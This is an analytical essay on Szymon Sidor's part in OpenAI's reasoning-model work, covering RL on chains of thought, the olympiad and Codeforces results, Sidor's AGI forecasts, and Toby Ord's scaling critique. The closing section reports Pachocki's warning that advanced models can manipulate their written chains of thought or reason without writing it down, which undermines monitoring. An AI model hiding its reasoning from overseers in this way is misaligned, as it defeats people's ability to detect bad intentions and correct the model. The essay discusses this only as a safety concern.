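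Take 17 × 24, which is 408. Suppose the model makes ten attempts. In eight it blurts out a number, and one of these happens to be right. In the other two it writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Three answers out of ten are right, so the average reward is 0.3. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.7 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.3. The total push on each habit is

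guessing: 1 × 0.7 + 7 × (−0.3) = −1.4

splitting the sum: 2 × 0.7 = +1.4

The model becomes more likely to split the sum, though nobody has shown it how to multiply. A lucky guess earns the same reward as careful work because the reward depends only on the answer, but over thousands of sums, splitting earns it more often. If splitting succeeds nine times in ten and guessing once in ten, a model that splits 20 per cent of the time gets 26 per cent of its sums right, while one that splits 90 per cent of the time gets 82 per cent right.

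In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, Pachocki explained why this differs from asking GPT-4 to think aloud. GPT-4 had learned to predict what a person would write, so its chain of thought imitated how a person might approach the problem. "It is not their thinking," Pachocki said of such models, whose workings are unlike a human brain. The aim was to teach them "their own way to think". This took a lot of bug fixing and some insights from other researchers at OpenAI. Eventually the chains of thought began to change, though they were still in legible English.

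The arithmetic example supports Pachocki's view. Pretraining rewards the model for writing what an author would have written next, whether or not that helps solve the problem. Written solutions also tend to leave out the author's false starts, so imitation gives a model little practice in recovering from its own. RL reinforces any habit that leads to right answers, including clumsy ones that wouldn't appear in a textbook. But the model's reasoning departs only partly from human thinking, because RL can strengthen only what the model already writes occasionally, and at first all of that comes from human text.

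OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Metz (2024) reported that the model, known inside the company as "Strawberry", was designed to compute for longer before answering, and that it could not yet browse the web or accept uploaded files.

### Programming contests, with and without a hand-built strategy

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the fullest public account of these models that carries Sidor's name. It lists Sidor as one of six people responsible for data preparation and Pachocki as one of four leaders. Both had a personal connection to competitive programming. In *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, Sidor called the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world contest for school-age programmers, "a big part of my life".

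The paper compares three systems. The first is o1, a general model. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with further RL on hard programming problems and a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 olympiad. The third is an early version of o3, o1's successor, which had much more RL training but no strategy made for the contest.

An IOI problem consists of subtasks with separate points, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The model also wrote code to generate 256 test inputs and to check that they were valid. The system then grouped programs into clusters that gave identical outputs on all the inputs. It scored each cluster by combining a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from previous years. The system went through the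 subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the highest-scoring cluster.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems, like the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored about 156, so the selection strategy added nearly 60 points. But when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had evidently written much better programs than the strategy selected.

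OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The submissions scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal within the normal submission limit. o3 had also learned to check its own work. When it could not easily tell whether a fast program was correct, it often wrote a slow, simple one that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. This check did part of the job of the procedure that engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

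Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show the same order. They work much like chess ratings, and OpenAI estimated them by simulating recent contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
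| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

On such a scale, a lead of 510 points means o3 would finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95 per cent of the time. o3 also improved on tasks other than puzzles, scoring 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults.

The paper concludes that large-scale RL makes hand-built strategies unnecessary. The olympiad results support this, but they don't cleanly separate the effect of more training from the effect of removing the strategy. o3 had far more training than o1-ioi, and the paper does not report how o3 would have done with the hand-built strategy added. o3 also relied on a very simple rule chosen by people, which was to submit the programs that took the most computation. On Codeforces, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 attempts at each problem. In one case only six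 attempts were correct, so ten submissions picked at random would have had a 5 per cent chance of including a correct one, but the top-ranked attempt was correct.

Weaker models have since benefited from the kind of strategy that o3 made unnecessary. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) added clustering, ranking and round-robin submissions to gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. It reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. An OpenAI model had already reached that level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving only the sixth problem unanswered, and two of its makers discussed the result with Scientific American. By April 2026, OpenAI was using Codex, its coding agent, for most of its actual coding, according to Pachocki,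 as reported in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

### From Q* to o1, and Sidor's share

The evidence linking Q* to o1 is mainly a series of reported name changes. In July 2024, Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Strawberry had formerly been known as Q*. Two months later, according to Metz, OpenAI released Strawberry as o1. People now routinely equate the two, and Kris Yotam's wiki titles its article on o1 "Q*". The timing also fits, since Pachocki said in July 2025 that reasoning had been "the big focus of ours for the past two years or so", which goes back to the months before the leaks.

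Therefore, o1 probably grew out of the project the press called Q*. It is unclear how much of the original method survived, because nobody has published a description of Q*, and the 2023 reports focused on computer-generated data and school mathematics, which could fit several techniques.

The evidence for Sidor's importance comes from people with reasons to be generous or from anonymous sources. Altman wrote that Pachocki and Sidor, "together with Ilya and Lukasz", had driven the early ideas behind the advance in reasoning. "Lukasz" is presumably Łukasz Kaiser, one of the leaders named in both the o1 credits and the programming paper. Altman had reason to flatter Pachocki and Sidor but not Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, so this claim is more believable than the rest of the tribute. It also agrees with what The Information's unnamed sources said in 2023, before OpenAI had a reasoning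 model to promote or credits to assign, though those sources may have had a stake in who got the credit.

OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 names seven leaders of the reasoning research, including Sidor and Pachocki, with Jerry Tworek as overall leader. Sutskever is one of 21 "foundational contributors". Companies write such lists partly to keep their staff happy, but several hundred colleagues could see if a name was badly out of place. Hunter Lightman, another foundational contributor, was also describing his own work when he said in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) that research at OpenAI was "bottom up" and that the company backed o1 once the researchers had shown their evidence.

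Sidor's own description of the job is the most modest. Asked on OpenAI's podcast what it involved, Sidor answered "random things", then explained that it was mostly hands-on work with some leadership. This fits Sidor's roles as vice lead on GPT-4 and in preparing data for the programming paper. On this evidence, Sidor was very probably one of about four people who started the reasoning work, and one of a much larger group who turned it into o1. It is unclear from these sources which of the early ideas were Sidor's.

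## What Sidor has said in public about progress towards AGI

Almost all of Sidor's public statements about AGI come from two podcasts released about two weeks apart in the summer of 2025. Before AGI's *Building AI* (2025), released on 31 July, is Madry's interview with Sidor and Pachocki and covers Sidor's early doubts. OpenAI's *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, released on 15 August, contains a forecast about the economy. Neither host was likely to press very hard, since Madry had resigned alongside Sidor in 2023 and OpenAI produced the other podcast. Both transcripts are machine-generated and may contain occasional errors. No dated post about AGI or scaling has been found on Sidor's X account, @sidorszymon.

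### From doubt to a "personal AGI moment"

Sidor joined OpenAI for the technology and had little regard for the mission. Sidor told Madry that building AGI "sounded honestly a little bit BS to me initially" and that very short timelines were hard to believe.

One of Sidor's early memories of OpenAI is a staff outing to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Someone on stage asked everyone who expected AI within five years to raise a hand, but asked SpaceX employees to keep theirs down. Sidor first thought the speaker was Altman and then, after a correction, that it was probably Musk. Sidor and Pachocki looked at each other and smirked. Sidor thought the AI researchers' votes were "random noise", so there was no point in leaving out the rocket engineers.

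This fits the rest of Sidor's description of early OpenAI, where famous researchers felt inferior to one another, lunches were often quiet, and people thought for a long time before they spoke. The research was similarly awkward, because "we didn't really know what we were doing". Still, if the outing took place in 2017, the five years ended in 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so by Sidor's own later standard the people who raised their hands were nearly right. They may just have been lucky, and a show of hands in front of an employer is poor evidence of what people believe.

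That later standard was personal. Sidor called GPT-4 "my personal AGI moment" because it sometimes wrote things Sidor found surprising, which is not a claim that GPT-4 was AGI. Even then, ChatGPT felt to Sidor like a "slightly better Google". Sidor began to find the models useful only with deep research, which OpenAI released about two years after GPT-4. The tool searches the web and writes up what it finds, and Sidor said it rarely made things up.

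### The argument from "this movie is not bad"

On OpenAI's podcast, Sidor complained about headlines that presented an economic impact from AI of "only like 3% or 5%" as proof that progress was slowing or had been exaggerated. Sidor's answer began with a program from about 2015, before Sidor joined OpenAI, that was meant to tell praise from criticism. When Pachocki tried it, it correctly classified "this movie is bad" as negative and "this movie is good" as positive, but it also classified "this movie is not bad" as negative.

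Sidor then listed the advances since. In 2017, OpenAI found that a network trained only to predict the text of reviews had also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, a discovery known as the sentiment neuron. Pachocki told Before AGI that this was the real turning point, since most discussion of language models until then had been about grammar and hardly touched on meaning. GPT-2 produced a whole paragraph that made sense, which felt like a breakthrough at the time. GPT-3, GPT-4 and deep research followed, and then models that could compete in programming contests, a skill that had taken Sidor years of work to develop.

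Set out step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. Ten years ago, AI could barely handle a negated adjective. Its economic effect, if anyone had measured it, would have been something like 0.00001 per cent.
2. AI has improved very quickly since then, and its effect is now about 3 per cent.
3. An effect that has grown this much in ten years is no sign of a slowdown.
4. There is therefore "no reason not to believe that in a year it will be 10%", and 20 per cent a year after that.

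The third step is right but limited. The headlines mistook a low level for slow progress, and a single reading of 3 per cent cannot show whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. That would take at least two readings of the same quantity, and the earlier one here is a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

The fourth step depends heavily on that figure of speech. Growth from 0.00001 to 3 per cent is growth by a factor of 300,000. Spread evenly over ten years, this comes to

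300,000^(1/10) ≈ 3.5 per year.

At that rate, 3 per cent would become 10.6 after one more year, almost exactly Sidor's first number. It would reach 37 per cent after two years, well above Sidor's second number, and pass 100 after three. Sidor's forecast is therefore more cautious than the trend it is based on. But Sidor could just as well have started from 0.001 per cent, since the story about the film review gives no reason to prefer one starting point over the other. The yearly factor would then be 2.2, and the same method would give 6.7 per cent after one year and 15 after two.

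There is also an unspoken premise that economic effects keep pace with what the models can do. Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, questioned this three months later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said, "The models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply," and found this very confusing. Sidor's experience with GPT-4 also suggests a lag, since the model's abilities were astonishing well before they were of much use. Yann Dubois, another OpenAI researcher, attributed the lag to reliability. According to The Transcript Desk, in *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, Dubois said that OpenAI's tools had become dependable enough for a good part of the company's own work only around the previous December, and that the "last mile" was still the biggest challenge.

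### Three per cent of what?

Sidor did not say which headlines he meant or what the 3 per cent measured, and how to interpret the forecast depends heavily on both.

If it is extra output, an economy that would have produced 100 without AI produces 103 with it. A rise to 110 the next year and 120 the year after would add 6.8 and then 9.1 percentage points to growth. With ordinary growth of 2 per cent as well, the economy would grow by about 9 per cent in the first year and 11 per cent in the second. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2 per cent annual growth of the past two and a half centuries, which already includes the effects of many inventions.

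The number could also be the share of working time that AI saves, which can rise without any technical progress. If 30 per cent of workers use AI and each saves a tenth of the working day, the total saving is 3 per cent, and it rises to 10 per cent if everyone adopts the same tools. On this reading Sidor's first number is quite possible, but it would mostly reflect how fast offices adopt AI rather than how fast AI research is progressing.

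The first year of the forecast ended in August 2026. If Sidor meant economic output, the forecast almost certainly failed for that year, since growth of 9 per cent in a rich country would be impossible to overlook. The other readings can't be definitively checked because he named no quantity and no country.

At about that time, OpenAI published figures on its own use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. By that count, agents supplied about three quarters of all the effort, far more than 20 per cent. Kahn also calls this research output, but OpenAI's own word was "effort", and a day of effort may produce nothing. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour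 jobs that agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once. OpenAI also sells the agents and may be the most favourable workplace in the world for them. Its figure shows how far adoption can go when cost and reluctance hardly matter. That makes Sidor's optimism easier to understand, since a researcher who sees this every day could easily misjudge how soon a hospital or a building firm will use agents as heavily.

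### Olympiads, ChatGPT and the definition of AGI

A few years before the interviews, Sidor and Pachocki were still looking for a definition of AGI, and one candidate was a model that could solve every problem at a mathematical olympiad. Sidor said they considered it because a model that good at mathematical reasoning ought to be able to disrupt many other fields that people can describe mathematically.

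The definition has the advantage that anyone can check whether a model meets it. It also implies that a model that masters contest mathematics will have broad practical power. By August 2025 OpenAI had a model that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and Pachocki already doubted this implication. He said in the same interview that conversation, mathematics and research had once seemed about equally far off, but had turned out to be quite distinct abilities. When GPT-2 and GPT-3 were current, a better score on one test usually meant a better model overall. Developers have since found efficient ways to train for one skill, so a model can be much better at mathematics than at writing, and its mathematics score is a weaker guide to its other abilities.

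Later progress in mathematics supports his view. AI has moved from contest problems, which already have known solutions and which a gifted teenager can finish in an afternoon, to questions that professional mathematicians had left open for decades. The programme notes for the OpenAI Podcast episode *Defining AGI and the road ahead* describe a later episode in which the researcher Ernest Ryu explains how ChatGPT helped to solve a problem that had been open for 42 years. Systems that can do this have passed, or nearly passed, any reasonable version of the olympiad test. If the old definition were a good one, AGI would already be here and the disruption of other fields would be well under way.

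Some people at OpenAI accept at least the first half of that. In Achiam and Jaffee's *Did we already reach AGI?* (2026), Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, said that society may already have entered the age of AGI without fully noticing, because people get used to each new ability. He may be right, but a threshold that society can cross without noticing is not much use as a measure. It seems more likely that the olympiad definition describes one hard component of AGI rather than the whole.

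The mistake might have arisen because the people who choose the tests very often used to be good at them, and Sidor was aware of this possibility. The transcript of the OpenAI podcast has the host telling a story about enthusiastically reporting on the olympiad to a colleague, who replied, "what's IMO". The speaker was probably Sidor, since the host's next remark, that this colleague speaks about five languages, reads like a response to someone else's anecdote. Sidor certainly went on to say that programming contests feel important to people at OpenAI who grew up with them, and that they may mean little to someone who cares about history.

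As a partial remedy, Sidor suggested looking at how much people use ChatGPT. This is "not a perfect metric but at least helps keep us honest", because users bring every sort of task and researchers don't choose the tasks. Sidor admitted that the metric had many pitfalls but didn't list any. One is surely that people also use a product because it is free, pleasant or already open on the screen. Another is that OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT, so the company will always find its usage an attractive measure.

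Pachocki raised a different objection, that usage reflects only as much computing as one person is willing to pay for. He expected companies to soon spend vastly more on single results, such as a new technology, that many people could use. One such result might matter more than a billion conversations but would barely register in the usage figures. Pachocki's metric is closer to what most people fear or hope for from AGI, though Sidor's is better at exposing the prejudices of contest winners. Neither metric establishes when AGI has arrived.

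### Ord's case against extending the curve

The latest advance on Sidor's list, the contest models, came from reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In November 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that progress at this stage was rapid for a reason that cannot last.

Ord started from the pair of charts with which OpenAI had introduced o1. They show its score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, against two kinds of computing power: the amount spent on RL during training, and the amount spent on inference, meaning the time the model gets to think when somebody uses it. In the middle of each chart the score rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute:

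score ≈ constant + s × log₁₀(compute)

For inference, s (the gain per tenfold increase) is about 30 points, so a hundredfold increase takes the score from 20 to 80 per cent. For RL, s is about half that, and a hundredfold increase takes the score from 33 to 66 per cent. Going from 20 to 80 per cent by RL alone would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

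Ten times as much RL helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many words. This was still very good value while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. If pretraining costs 1 and RL costs r, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). Each row of the following table gives about the same improvement.

| RL as a share of pretraining, before | After | Total training cost multiplied by |
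|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI, Musk's AI company, suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

Ord also estimated how much more RL it would take to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier studies equate that with about 1,000 times more inference. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so the jump would take about 1,000,000 times more RL. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, this would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of the original size and then using the world's entire electricity production for five years. Ord allowed for another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time.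 After that, he argued, developers would have to get most further gains by having models think for longer, which costs money every time anyone uses them.

The slopes come from one company's charts, and the training curves cover a single contest. The million-fold figure is less certain, as it rests partly on a study of board games, and Ord called it an educated guess. But the central point depends only on the rough slopes and the arithmetic in the table. It exposes a weakness in Sidor's argument, because extrapolating from the past ten years assumes that the next steps will take about as many resources as the last ones did.

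The best reply to Ord is the progress OpenAI made in the ten months after he wrote. It began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model that it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and its agents took over a large part of the daily work of research. That progress would disprove a prediction of a standstill, but Ord's calculation holds the training methods fixed. Better algorithms, data and practice problems can all shift the curve without a million times more chips, and such improvements were also responsible for much of the ten years of progress Sidor described.

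Later evidence on costs tends to support Ord. According to Kahn, the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents by mid-August 2026, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The tenth who spent the most were spending more than $7,000 a day. Part of this is because the agents have more work to do, but one would also expect such spending if progress increasingly depends on paying for more computing each time a model is used. Such costs would also slow the spread of AI to businesses with smaller budgets, and Sidor's 20 per cent depends on that spread at least as much as on the models.

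### Automated research and the question of safety

OpenAI is counting on AI to find better algorithms. According to Kahn, the company set a goal in autumn 2025 of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measures, it had met this goal. Its next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. If that works, progress over the next ten years may be faster than the past ten suggest. For now, people still set the priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers give to agents.

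The company also wrote that it did not yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely. No statement on safety or alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions, can be clearly attributed to Sidor. The opening excerpts of the Before AGI episode include a remark that such a powerful technology "clearly deserves some level of control". The transcript attributes it to the interviewer, but any of the three speakers could have said it.

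Pachocki has been much more explicit. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published the same day as OpenAI's report and described by Kahn, he wrote that modern AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody can assume it follows human principles by default. His most specific worry is about reasoning models' chains of thought (CoT). In July 2025 he had noted that these were still in legible English, which lets developers read them for signs of bad intentions. Fourteen months later he warned that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate what they write there, and can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing down any of their reasoning. "Our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing," he wrote.

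He concluded that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make those standards compulsory. Yet he also thought the need to build defences against dangerous AI was a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular. It is at least hard to act on, because a model built for defence can itself be dangerous.

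These are Pachocki's views, and his long collaboration with Sidor doesn't mean Sidor shares them. But they matter for Sidor's forecast. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, progress could level off because developers or governments decide to restrain it, even while the methods still work and there is money to pay for them.
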